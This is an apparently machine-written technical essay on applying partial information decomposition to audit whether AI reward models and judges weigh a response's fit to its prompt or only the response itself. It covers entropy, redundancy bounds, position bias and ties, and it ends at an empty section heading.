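# Partial information decomposition as a test of whether an AI evaluator's preferences depend on the prompt or only on the response

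## What an evaluator reads, and how information is measured

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method in information theory for dividing up the information that several inputs carry about one output. With two inputs, it separates information that both carry, information that only one carries, and information that is available only from the two together. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced PID as a general tool with possible uses in fields such as neuroscience, genetics and machine learning.

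A similar problem arises in AI development. Developers train and test language models using other models that judge responses. Such an evaluator receives a prompt and one or more responses, and returns a score or a choice. It should judge each response as an answer to its prompt. But an evaluator that uses only the response can still be accurate on ordinary data, so measuring accuracy there will not reveal the fault. PID is a candidate test for it.

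### Reward models and AI judges

Evaluators come in two main kinds, which *RRC* (2026) labels discriminative and generative. The discriminative kind is the classic reward model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers usually build it. They feed a language model the prompt followed by one response. At the last token (a token is a word or part of a word), the model has an internal vector that represents the whole text, and a small added layer turns this vector into a single number, the score. Developers use scores to pick the best of several responses, or as the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model towards responses that people prefer.

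The generative kind, an AI judge, is a language model that writes its verdict. It receives the prompt, two responses and an instruction on how to judge them. In *GRAM* (2025), the instruction is to compare the responses on quality, relevance and clarity and to return "A" or "B". Lambert reprints a longer instruction from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, under which the judge must give a short explanation before its verdict, may declare a tie, and must not favour a response for its length or position. Such instructions mention relevance to the prompt but do not guarantee that the verdict depends on the prompt.

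The reward gap is the difference between the scores a reward model gives two responses under the same prompt. The preference label records which of two responses, presented in random order, the evaluator chooses. A judge gives this label directly, while a reward model's label is derived from the reward gap.

### From a reward gap to a choice

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the gap to the choice. Each item has a positive strength p, and the probability that A beats B is p_A / (p_A + p_B). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, and dividing through by e^(r_A) gives

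P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A gap of zero gives even odds. A gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

Each training example consists of a prompt, a response that people chose, and one that they rejected. The loss, the quantity to be minimized in training, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the chosen response being preferred. The loss is 0.69 when the model gives both responses the same reward, 0.05 when the chosen response's reward is 3 higher, and 3.05 when it is 3 lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

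The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so a developer could add any fixed amount to every score under a given prompt without changing the choice probabilities. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, write this amount as c(x), a function of the prompt x alone. For six reward models, they subtracted from each score the model's average score for that prompt, which they estimated from separate reference responses. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged. But when they pooled the responses to all prompts and kept the top 30% by score, the mean helpfulness of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale of 0 to 4. A score can therefore depend on the prompt in a useful way even when the preference between two responses does not depend on the prompt at all, so an audit has to specify whether it is testing scores or preferences.

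### Why the loss can fall when the prompt is ignored

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out a weakness in this training. There are far more possible responses than any dataset contains, so different examples typically contain different pairs of responses. The loss falls whenever the gap within each pair grows, and a model can widen that gap while ignoring the prompt.

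Real datasets support this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 samples. In each, two different language models each wrote one response to the prompt, and at least three people compared the two. The responses average 1,695 characters, so the same two texts will hardly ever appear together under another prompt. Other datasets also have few responses per prompt. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) reports two for almost every prompt in HelpSteer2, four for nearly every prompt in UltraFeedback and an average of 2.82 in OASST1.

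A lookup table could assign +3 to every chosen response and −3 to every rejected one without using the prompt. Every gap would be 6, and the loss would be 0.0025 per example, close to its minimum of zero. The table fails only if the same two responses appear under two prompts with the preference reversed. Any nonzero gap then lowers the loss under one prompt but raises it by more under the other, so the best gap is zero, with a loss of 0.69 for each. Ordinary preference data contain almost no such conflicts.

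Lambert notes that developers usually train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting, which limits memorisation. A reward model is more likely to neglect the prompt by relying on some general feature of responses, such as length. Mao and colleagues built a training set in which the chosen response was the longer one in 80% of pairs, and a small reward model under standard training quickly overfitted to length. They also built a set in which the same two responses could receive opposite verdicts under different prompts. To do this, they copied half of the original pairs, added a request for a response as long or as short as possible to each copied prompt, and reversed the verdict to match. A model trained on this set still judged mainly by the response alone, and it averaged 46.4% on the benchmark RewardBench, against 52.0% for a model trained on the original pairs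 alone. The model had only a billion parameters, and a larger one might have done better. Still, the training loss clearly allows an evaluator to neglect the prompt, and prompt-swapping experiments suggest that some well-regarded reward models do so to a considerable degree.

The audit must therefore determine whether a preference comes from the response alone or from how the response fits the prompt. Suppose an evaluator prefers a three-page history of Paris to the single word "Paris". That preference is right if the prompt was a request for an essay, but wrong if it was "Name the capital of France in one word". An evaluator that always favours length will be right on every essay prompt, so nobody will notice the bias on a test set full of them. Some response-only preference is harmless, since gibberish is a bad answer to almost any prompt. The audit therefore has to measure how much of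 the preference depends on the response alone and how much depends on its fit with the prompt.

### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures dependence in bits. All the definitions use the same invented evaluator as an example. Half of its prompts ask for a long answer and half for a short one, and X is the requested length. Each prompt comes with a longer and a shorter response in random order, and Y is the position of the longer one, first or second. The evaluator chooses the longer response when the prompt asks for a long answer and chooses at random when the prompt asks for a short one. The target T is the preference label, which is the position the evaluator chooses.

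*Entropy* is the uncertainty in a variable before anyone observes anything else:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes t and p(t) is the probability of each. The evaluator chooses the first and second positions equally often, so H(T) is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. A label that came out "first" three times in four would have an entropy of 0.811 bits.

*Mutual information* is the average amount of uncertainty about one variable that knowledge of another removes:

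I(Y;T) = H(T) − H(T|Y),

where H(T|Y) is the entropy of T that remains, on average, once Y is known. The evaluator chooses the longer response three times in four: always for half of the prompts, and half the time for the rest. Someone who knows where the longer response stands is thus left with 0.811 bits of uncertainty, and I(Y;T) is 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. The request on its own is no help in predicting whether the evaluator will choose the first or the second position, so I(X;T) is zero.

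*Conditional mutual information* is the same reduction for someone who already knows a third variable:

I(X;T|Y) = H(T|Y) − H(T|X,Y).

When both the request and the position are known, the label is certain for half of the prompts and has a 50% chance of going either way for the other half, which leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty. The request therefore adds 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits of information once the position is known, although it gives no information on its own. An auditor who measured only the mutual information between prompt and label would wrongly conclude that the evaluator ignores the prompt.

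The *chain rule* joins these quantities. The information that both sources carry together is the information from one of them plus whatever the other then adds:

I(X,Y;T) = I(Y;T) + I(X;T|Y) = 0.189 + 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

Starting with the request gives the same total, I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X) = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 bits. But the order changes how much each source appears to contribute, and the chain rule gives no reason to prefer one order over the other.

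### Interaction information, and where it fails

Two extreme cases show what a better account has to separate. Both start from fair bits, which are variables equally likely to be 0 or 1.

In the *exclusive-or* case, X and Y are independent and T is 1 exactly when they differ. An evaluator that always respects the requested length behaves this way. Let X be 1 if the prompt asks for a short answer, and Y be 1 if the longer response is second. The evaluator chooses the second response when exactly one of these holds. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) shows that, for this function, each input alone carries 0 bits about the target and the two together carry 1 bit. Information that is available only from both inputs together is called synergy.

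In the *identical-copy* case, X and Y are always the same bit and T is a copy of it. Suppose half of the prompts are in English and half in French, every response is in the language of its prompt, and a reward model gives a high score to everything in English and a low score to everything in French. Either source alone supplies the full bit and the other then adds nothing, which is called redundancy. We cannot tell from the data whether the model used the language of the prompt or of the response.

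*Interaction information* compares what a source carries alone with what it adds when the other is known:

I(X;T) − I(X;T|Y), which equals I(X;T) + I(Y;T) − I(X,Y;T).

The difference is 0 − 1 = −1 bit for the exclusive-or and 1 − 0 = +1 bit for the identical copy. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (Banerjee and Griffith, 2015) uses this sign convention and calls the quantity co-information. Williams and Beer subtract in the opposite order, as does *Quantifying and Visualizing Attribute Interactions*, so in their papers a positive value points to synergy.

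Neither convention helps when redundancy and synergy occur together. Banerjee and Griffith give an example in which the target holds two bits, one that both sources share and one that is the exclusive-or of their remaining bits. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) uses a letter and a digit for the same mixture. Either source reveals the letter, but only the pair reveals the digit. Each source provides 1 bit about the target alone and 1 more bit once the other is known, so the interaction information is zero. It is also zero when the target records two independent bits, one from each source. The table compares the four cases, in bits.

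| Target | X alone | Y alone | Both together | X once Y is known | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of X and Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Copy of two identical bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Shared bit plus exclusive-or bit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One separate bit from each source | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows have the same mutual information in every column, but they describe very different reward models. Both models give scores of 0, 1, 2 or 3. One adds 2 points if the exchange is in English and 1 point if the response has the length that the prompt requests. The other adds 2 points if the prompt is about science and 1 point if the response has a tidy layout, with topic and layout unrelated. Only the model that rewards the requested length checks whether the response fits the prompt, although the other model's scores also depend on the prompt.

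Partial cancellation is just as much of a problem, because the sign then shows only which effect is larger. With three sources, such as a prompt and two responses that the auditor treats separately, the sign no longer shows even that. Williams and Beer compare a target that requires all three sources, the exclusive-or of three bits, with a target that all three sources copy. The interaction information is +1 bit for both.

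They attribute the problem to the formula, which gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy. To fix this, they propose PID, which assigns each a separate, nonnegative amount. For the two reward models above, a sound version of PID should find one bit of synergy in the model that rewards the requested length and none in the model that rewards tidy layout.

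## Redundant, unique and synergistic information

With two sources, PID divides the information that the prompt X and the response Y jointly carry about a target T, such as a score or a preference label, into four atoms. These are redundancy (R), synergy (S) and the *unique information* that only the prompt (U_X) or only the response (U_Y) supplies.

### Three equations for four atoms

Williams and Beer connect these atoms to mutual information. Someone who sees only the prompt obtains the redundant information and whatever is unique to the prompt, and the same goes for the response. Someone who sees both obtains all four atoms:

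I(X;T) = R + U_X

I(Y;T) = R + U_Y

I(X,Y;T) = R + U_X + U_Y + S.

An auditor who knows how often each combination of prompt, response and output occurs can compute all three left-hand sides, but three equations cannot determine four unknowns. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2025) also gives I(X;T|Y) = U_X + S and I(Y;T|X) = U_Y + S, but these follow from the first three equations. For example, subtracting the second of the original three equations from the third gives U_X + S on the right and, by the chain rule, I(X;T|Y) on the left.

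One more quantity therefore has to come from a definition, and most versions of PID define redundancy. The other three atoms then follow:

U_X = I(X;T) − R

U_Y = I(Y;T) − R

S = I(X,Y;T) − I(X;T) − I(Y;T) + R.

Each additional bit of redundancy removes one bit from each kind of unique information and adds one bit to synergy. Synergy rises because the more the two sources overlap, the less of the total information they cover between them when read separately, and the rest must be synergy. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that a definition of synergy, for example, could serve equally well as the starting point instead of a definition of redundancy.

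The last formula also shows that interaction information, with the sign convention used here, equals R − S. In both of the reward models for which it had the same value, each source carries 1 bit and the two together carry 2 bits, so U_X = U_Y = 1 − R and S = R. R should be 1 for the model that rewards the requested length and 0 for the model that rewards a tidy layout, and both values satisfy the equations. A formula for redundancy that uses only the three mutual informations must give the same answer for both models, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

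### What a redundancy measure should satisfy

There are many ways for a redundancy measure to use details of the probabilities that the three mutual informations don't contain. In *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches proposed since 2010 and find no consensus on which is best. Researchers therefore compare measures by the requirements they meet. The table lists the five requirements that matter most here and how many measures meet each one for two sources, according to the same paper. Red(X,Y;T) is the redundancy a measure assigns to the two sources, and Red(X;T) is what it assigns to the prompt alone.

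| Requirement | In symbols | Measures that meet it, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-redundancy | Red(X;T) = I(X;T) | 19 |
| Symmetry | Red(X,Y;T) = Red(Y,X;T) | 19 |
| Monotonicity | Red(X,Y;T) ≤ Red(X;T), with equality if Y determines X | 14 |
| Non-negative redundancy | Red(X,Y;T) ≥ 0 | 16 |
| Non-negative atoms | R, U_X, U_Y and S are all ≥ 0 | 10 |

*Self-redundancy* means that the redundancy of a single source is all the information it carries about the target, which links the new quantity to Shannon's theory. *Symmetry* means that the order of the sources makes no difference. *Monotonicity* means that adding a source never increases redundancy, just as three people cannot have more knowledge in common than two of them do. Redundancy stays the same if the added source determines one already included. For example, if every response quotes its prompt in full, the response determines the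 prompt and so reveals everything the prompt reveals about the score.

*Non-negative redundancy* follows from self-redundancy and monotonicity. Lyu and colleagues prove this by adding a third source that always has the same value. The prompt and the response each determine this constant, so by the equality condition both can be dropped without changing the redundancy. The redundancy therefore equals the information the constant carries about the target, which is zero. Adding the constant cannot have increased the redundancy, so the original value was at least zero.

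*Non-negative atoms* is a stronger requirement than non-negative redundancy. Suppose each source carries 0.9 bits about the target and the two together carry 1 bit. A measure that put redundancy at 0.4 bits would satisfy non-negative redundancy, but synergy would be 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.4 = −0.4 bits. Negative synergy is hard to interpret for an evaluator. Some researchers deliberately allow negative atoms and interpret them as misinformation.

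### The limits on redundancy

The requirements restrict redundancy to a range. By monotonicity, Red(X,Y;T) is at most Red(X;T), which by self-redundancy equals I(X;T). Symmetry allows the same argument with the sources exchanged, so redundancy is also at most I(Y;T). It therefore cannot exceed the smaller of the two. A lower limit comes from non-negative atoms. Redundancy cannot be below zero, and synergy is negative unless R is at least I(X;T) + I(Y;T) − I(X,Y;T). Together,

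max(0, I(X;T) + I(Y;T) − I(X,Y;T)) ≤ R ≤ min(I(X;T), I(Y;T)).

*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows that the width of this range is the smallest of four quantities: I(X;T), I(Y;T), I(X;T|Y) and I(Y;T|X). If any of them is zero, every version of PID with non-negative atoms gives the same answer. This happens with the earlier evaluator that follows requests for long answers but not for short ones. The request alone carries no information about the label, so R and U_X are both zero. The response has 0.189 bits of unique information, and the remaining 0.311 bits are synergy.

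Often the range is wide. Suppose a reward model gives a high score only if the prompt asks for code and the response contains code. Each of these is true half of the time, independently of the other. Each source alone then carries 0.311 bits about whether the score is high, and the two together carry 0.811 bits. Redundancy can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits:

| | Redundancy | Unique to prompt | Unique to response | Synergy |
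|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Upper limit | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Established measures disagree about this distribution, which is the logical AND of two fair bits, and synergy makes up between 23% and 62% of the total depending on the definition. Van Santen and colleagues find that one measure gives 0.082 bits of redundancy and three give the upper limit, while a feature-importance method called Hi-Fi corresponds to the lower limit. They consider both limits defensible, because the mutual informations do not determine whether the 0.311 bits from one source are the same information as the 0.311 bits from the other. Either source alone can rule out a high score, which suggests redundancy, but the prompt and the response are statistically independent, so it is not obvious what information they could share.

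Shannon's theory determines the difference between redundancy and synergy and the difference between the two kinds of unique information. If we also require the atoms to be non-negative, it gives a range for each one. An auditor can report all of this without choosing a redundancy measure, but needs one to determine where the atoms lie within their ranges.

The lower limit on redundancy gives the least synergy and the most unique information, and the upper limit does the reverse. The cautious choice of limit therefore depends on the claim. An auditor who wants to show that an evaluator checks whether the response fits the prompt should use the synergy at the lower limit. To show that the evaluator judges by the response alone, the auditor should use the response's unique information at the upper limit. In the code example, the synergy is at least 0.189 bits under every version of PID with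 non-negative atoms, which supports the first claim. The response's unique information can be zero, so the second claim has no support that holds under all of these versions.

The atoms also depend on which variable is the target, as Williams and Beer emphasise. Suppose the target in the code example is the prompt, and the sources are the score and the response. The response alone carries no information about the prompt, so redundancy must be zero and synergy is exactly 0.189 bits. With the score as the target, synergy could be as high as 0.5 bits. An audit is meant to find what determines the evaluator's output, so the output has to be the target.

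### Three sources and the redundancy lattice

A preference label depends on two responses, Y₁ and Y₂, which can be treated as separate sources alongside the prompt, X. With three sources, information can be available in many more ways. For instance, a piece of information might be available from the prompt alone and also from comparing the two responses, but not from either response alone. Williams and Beer write this atom as {X}{Y₁Y₂}. Each pair of braces holds a group of sources that is sufficient to obtain the information, and no smaller group inside it is sufficient. No group in an atom may contain another, because any information available from a smaller group is also available from a larger group that contains it.

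With two sources, this rule allows only {X}{Y}, {X}, {Y} and {XY}, which are redundancy, the two kinds of unique information and synergy. It allows 18 atoms with three sources, 166 with four, 7,579 with five and more than 5 × 10²² with eight. The number of equations grows much more slowly. Each non-empty group of sources gives one equation, so three sources give 7 and four give 15. A definition must therefore supply one missing quantity for two sources, 11 for three and 151 for four.

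The *redundancy lattice* orders these collections of groups. One collection is below another if every group in the higher one contains some group from the lower one, so {X}{Y} is below {X}, which is below {XY}. The redundancy at any point in the lattice includes all the information at the points below it, so we find an atom by taking the redundancy at its point and subtracting every atom below it. This procedure is called *Möbius inversion*. For two sources, we start with R at the bottom, subtract R from I(X;T) and from I(Y;T) to get the two kinds of unique information, and then subtract all three from I(X,Y;T) to get synergy. This gives the formulas above.

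### Treating the two responses as one source

To test whether a preference depends on the prompt or only on the responses, an audit does not need all 18 atoms. It can treat the two responses, in the order shown, as a single source Y = (Y₁,Y₂). Each of the 18 atoms then falls into one of the four categories of the two-source case. An atom counts as redundancy if the prompt and the pair of responses would each supply the information alone, as unique if only one of them would, and as synergy if neither would.

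| With the responses as one source | Atoms with three separate sources | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | {X}{Y₁}{Y₂}, {X}{Y₁}, {X}{Y₂}, {X}{Y₁Y₂} | 4 |
| Unique to the prompt | {X} | 1 |
| Unique to the responses | {Y₁}, {Y₂}, {Y₁}{Y₂}, {Y₁Y₂}, {Y₁}{XY₂}, {Y₂}{XY₁}, {Y₁Y₂}{XY₁}, {Y₁Y₂}{XY₂}, {Y₁Y₂}{XY₁}{XY₂} | 9 |
| Synergy | {XY₁}, {XY₂}, {XY₁}{XY₂}, {XY₁Y₂} | 4 |

Treating the two responses as a single source loses some detail. An evaluator might reject the first response because it is gibberish, or choose it because it is longer than the second. Recognizing gibberish requires only one response, while noticing a difference in length requires comparing the two, but both reasons count as unique to the responses. This is acceptable for the audit because neither reason involves the prompt. The synergy row also combines information that requires the prompt and one response with information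 that requires the prompt and both responses. All of this information requires the prompt and at least one response, as does checking whether a response fits the prompt.

Dropping one of the responses would also leave two sources, but an auditor would no longer know what the evaluator was comparing the other response with. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) compares dropping sources with merging them for neurons in image classifiers, where a full decomposition becomes impractical beyond five sources. Analysing only a sample of the neurons misses any interaction that involves more neurons than the sample contains. It can also make information look synergistic when a neuron outside the sample carries it alone. Merging neurons into groups avoids both problems because every neuron remains in the analysis.

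There is also a theoretical reason to stay with two sources. Liardi and colleagues find only three measures that guarantee non-negative atoms for three or more sources, and several widely used measures work only for two. Requirements that are compatible for two sources can also conflict for three. However, Van Santen and colleagues show that the limits on redundancy still hold when one of the sources is a merged group. The earlier length example used a merged source, because identifying the position of the longer response requires both responses.

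## Splitting the information behind a choice between two responses

Because of the limits on redundancy described earlier, an auditor's choice of measure doesn't matter when one source by itself carries no information about the target. When the target is a preference label, the prompt is such a source, provided that the two responses appear in random order and the evaluator has no bias towards either position. Each atom is then either zero or an ordinary mutual information.

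From here on, P is the prompt, Q is the pair of responses in the order shown, and L is the preference label, "first" or "second". They replace X, Y and T in the general formulas.

### Why the prompt alone does not predict the label

Let f(p,a,b) be the probability that the evaluator chooses the first response when the prompt is p, response a comes first and response b comes second. An evaluator without position bias is as likely to choose a in one position as in the other. When b comes first, choosing a means choosing "second", so

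f(p,a,b) = 1 − f(p,b,a).

Random order means that a coin toss, unrelated to the prompt or the responses, decides which response comes first. For a given prompt and two given responses, the probability of the label "first" is therefore

½ f(p,a,b) + ½ f(p,b,a) = ½ f(p,a,b) + ½ [1 − f(p,a,b)] = ½.

The probability is ½ for every pair of responses, so it is still ½ when we average over all the pairs that occur with a given prompt. The label is therefore equally likely to take either value under every prompt. H(L) and H(L|P) are both 1 bit, so I(P;L) is zero.

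A reward model has no position bias, because it scores each response separately. If the first response has a 73% chance of winning, swapping the two gives the new first response a 27% chance, so the first position averages 50%. An AI judge reads both responses at once, so its two probabilities may not average 50%.

The argument holds whether or not prompts and responses are independent. It therefore applies both to responses judged under their own prompts and to responses that the auditor assigns to prompts at random, although the sizes of the remaining atoms depend on which pairing is used.

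### What this leaves for the four atoms

The upper limit on redundancy, which rests on self-redundancy and monotonicity, is now zero:

R = Red(P,Q;L) ≤ Red(P;L) = I(P;L) = 0.

Non-negative redundancy gives R ≥ 0, so R is exactly zero. The other atoms follow from the usual formulas:

U_P = I(P;L) − R = 0

U_Q = I(Q;L) − R = I(Q;L)

S = I(P,Q;L) − I(P;L) − I(Q;L) + R = I(P,Q;L) − I(Q;L) = I(P;L|Q).

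The last step is the chain rule. The derivation uses only three of the requirements for a redundancy measure, and 14 of the 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues compare meet all three. Four of these 14 can produce negative atoms on other data, but not here. All the measures that apply to a preference label must give the same result. Not all 14 apply, since one is a formula for Gaussian variables and another requires every combination of outcomes to have nonzero probability.

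Three measures outside the 14 also give the same split. Matthias and colleagues isolate the condition that matters, which they call "No Information, No Redundancy" and which says that a source independent of the target shares no information about it. They show that one of the three measures meets this condition even though it allows negative atoms. The other two fail monotonicity only in its equality clause, which the derivation does not use. Only two of the remaining measures can give a different split, and both work outcome by outcome.

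The information unique to the prompt is zero because the responses appear in random order, so this does not mean that the evaluator ignores the prompt. A prompt can make the evaluator prefer the shorter response, but predicting "first" or "second" from that preference requires seeing which response is shorter. Any effect of the prompt on the label, beyond what the responses already predict, therefore appears as synergy. The label's single bit of entropy has three parts: I(Q;L), I(P;L|Q), and H(L|P,Q), the randomness that remains once the prompt and the responses are known.

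In their training method, Mao and colleagues take the model's probability of preferring one response in a pair and average it across the prompts that could accompany that pair. They call a label drawn with this average probability "prompt-free". The same average determines the response-unique information. If the average is w for a pair, someone who sees only that pair is as uncertain about the label as about the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability w. I(Q;L) is 1 bit minus this uncertainty, averaged over pairs.

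### Three toy evaluators

Suppose the instructions "be long" and "be short" are equally common, and each pair contains a longer and a shorter response that are otherwise alike. Then the only thing that matters about Q is the position of the longer response. The table gives the split in bits for three evaluators.

| Evaluator | Unique to the responses | Synergy | Left to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
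| Always picks the longer response | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Obeys the instruction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Obeys "be long", picks at random under "be short" | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.5 |

For the evaluator that always picks the longer response, that response's position determines the label, and the prompt adds no information. The obedient evaluator is the exclusive-or case again, and the half-obedient evaluator is the one from the earlier entropy calculations.

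Even a perfect evaluator can have response-unique information. An evaluator that picks the longer response 75% of the time under either instruction has 0.189 bits of it and no synergy. A perfectly obedient evaluator has the same 0.189 bits if three quarters of the prompts say "be long", because the longer response is then usually the right choice, but it also has 0.811 bits of synergy. If every prompt said "be long", the obedient evaluator would have the same split as one that always picks the longer response. An audit therefore needs prompts that call for different choices, or it will find no synergy even in a perfect evaluator.

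### Position bias

The half-obedient evaluator has no preference under "be short", and so far it has tossed a coin in those cases. A real judge may instead fall back on a position or, if the instructions allow it, declare a tie. Either habit changes the split:

| Under "be short", the evaluator | Prompt alone | Responses alone | Both together | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| picks at random | 0 | 0.189 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.311 |
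| picks the first response | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0 to 0.311 | 0.189 to 0.5 |
| declares a tie | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |

The ranges cover all versions of PID with non-negative atoms. In the middle row, the label is "second" only if the prompt says "be long" and the longer response comes second. This is a logical AND, as in the earlier example of a reward model that looks for code, and the definitions disagree about it in the same way.

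Position bias causes this disagreement only if it varies with the prompt. Suppose a judge follows the instruction half the time and otherwise picks the first response, whatever the instruction is. It chooses "first" 75% of the time under both instructions, so I(P;L) is still zero and the derivation still holds. Synergy is 0.311 bits, compared with 0.189 bits if the judge picked either response with equal probability whenever it did not follow the instruction. Synergy is higher with the bias because the judge then picks the second response only when following the instruction.

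Experiments with real judges suggest that position bias can vary with the layout of the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four language models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian at matched lengths. Four AI judges then compared the summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, they contradicted themselves by choosing the same position both times on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. They usually favoured the position next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary 76% of the time when the article came before the summaries, but only 41% of the time when it came after them. At these rates, if an auditor used the two layouts equally often and counted the layout as part of the prompt, the layout alone would provide about 0.09 bits of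 information about the label.

Keeping one layout removes that source of variation, but others may remain. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias depends on the task and is strongest when the responses are close in quality, so prompts that tend to produce two equally good answers would show more of it. Zarei and colleagues also suspect that judges fall back on position when they cannot tell the summaries apart. This explanation is tentative, because the pairs on which judges contradicted themselves were barely more similar than the others.

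Position bias also varies greatly between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a position effect close to zero for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a moderate one for GPT-4o-mini and a very strong one for Claude-Haiku-4.5. In 794 of the 908 comparisons where Claude-Haiku-4.5 changed its verdict after the responses were swapped, it picked the later response both times. It picked the earlier response both times in only one. None of these judges is among the strongest current models, so an auditor should measure the bias separately for each judge.

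The auditor can measure the violation by comparing how often the judge chooses "first" under different prompts. A small violation has a limited effect, because redundancy can never exceed I(P;L). In the example with two layouts, the choice of definition could change each atom by at most 0.09 bits. For a larger bias, the auditor can show the judge every pair in both orders, average the two probabilities of choosing a given response, and draw the label from that average. This label has no position bias, so in the table "picks the first response" becomes "picks at random" again, with 0.311 bits of synergy. But the result then describes a judge used in both orders. If people will use it in only one order, the bias is part of its behaviour, and the ranges describe it more accurately.

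### Unshuffled pairs and ties

Preference datasets usually store the response people chose separately from the one they rejected. If an auditor forgets to shuffle the two and always shows the chosen response first, an evaluator that always agrees with people will give the label "first" every time. The label then has no entropy, so every atom is zero regardless of how the evaluator reached its verdicts.

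Other fixed orders are more misleading. If the longer response always comes first, the obedient evaluator picks the first response when the instruction is "be long" and the second when it is "be short". The position of the longer response never changes, so it supplies no information, and the full bit counts as unique to the prompt. Synergy is zero even though the evaluator checks every response against its instruction.

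Ties cause a problem because they add a third label value whose frequency can depend on the prompt. In the bottom row of the table, ties occur only when the instruction is "be short", so the prompt alone gives a full bit of information about the label. Synergy could then be anything from 0 to 0.5 bits. A tie rate that is the same under every prompt would not cause this problem.

Dropping the ties distorts the result even more, because only the "be long" prompts remain, and the evaluator always picks the longer response under those. An evaluator that does use the instruction would then appear to ignore it, with 1 bit unique to the responses and no synergy. Breaking each tie with a coin toss avoids this and restores the split of 0.189 bits unique to the responses and 0.311 bits of synergy.

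An auditor also cannot assume that a tie option reveals which choices were close. When Zarei and colleagues offered one, judges used it in 0% to 26% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the layout. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, yet in the layout with the article first, its share of verdicts for the first summary rose from 76% to 85%. A tie option worked better when the judges first analyzed the summaries in writing on each criterion, such as coherence. Together, the written analysis and the tie option cut the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%, compared with judging by criterion without either. However, the judges then declared a tie in both orders on more than half of all comparisons, so the results of an audit that breaks those ties by coin toss will mostly reflect chance.

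In an audit of preferences, it is better to shuffle the order of the two responses, require the judge to choose one, and average over both orders if the judge favours a position.

### Why the target should be a label and not a score

If a reward model adds an offset c(p) to every score under prompt p, the offset cancels in the reward gap, so it cannot affect the label or any of the atoms. For example, raising every score by the same amount under a science prompt does not increase the synergy.

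A multiplier that depends on the prompt does not always cancel. Suppose a reward model scores the longer response 3 points higher under "be long" and 1 point higher under "be short". If the label records which response scores higher, the longer one always wins, and the split gives 1 bit unique to the responses and no synergy. Mao and colleagues treat the label as a random draw with the Bradley-Terry probability, so the longer response wins 95% of the time under "be long" and 73% under "be short". The response-unique information falls to 0.370 bits, synergy rises to 0.072 bits, and the remaining 0.558 bits are due to chance. This synergy is real, because the instruction changes how reliably the longer response wins, but the model never favours the shorter one. An auditor who wants to know whether prompts reverse preferences should label by the higher score.

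When the target is the score of a single response, the prompt usually carries information by itself, and the choice of definition matters again. The earlier reward model adds 2 points for a science prompt and 1 point for a tidy layout. Depending on the definition, its redundancy can be anything from 0 to 1 bit, and its synergy always equals its redundancy.

Researchers have disagreed about this case, known as the two-bit copy, since the beginning of PID. Liardi and colleagues count 13 of the 19 measures as assigning it no redundancy. Williams and Beer's original measure assigns it 1 bit of redundancy and therefore 1 bit of synergy, as if the model checked the layout against the topic. Critics object that this measure treats equal amounts of information from the two sources as redundant, even when the content differs.

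Liardi and colleagues trace the disagreement to two ways of looking at the target. If it is a pair of separate facts, one from each source, it contains nothing that the sources share. It can also be treated as one variable with four possible values, whose names are arbitrary. It then has no separate parts, and it is less obvious that independent sources must share nothing. A score fits the second description rather well, because the auditor receives it as a single number. If the same model compares a tidy response with an untidy one, the topic's 2 points cancel and the tidy response always wins. All the measures covered by the derivation then give 1 bit unique to the responses and no synergy.

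Using the reward gap as the target does not avoid the problem. In the model with gaps of 3 and 1, the size of the gap identifies the instruction and its sign identifies the position of the longer response, so the gap is another two-bit copy. Subtracting each prompt's average score, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did, is not enough either, because it removes only the offset. If scores are more spread out under some prompts than under others, the prompt still carries information about them.

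## When the response reveals the prompt

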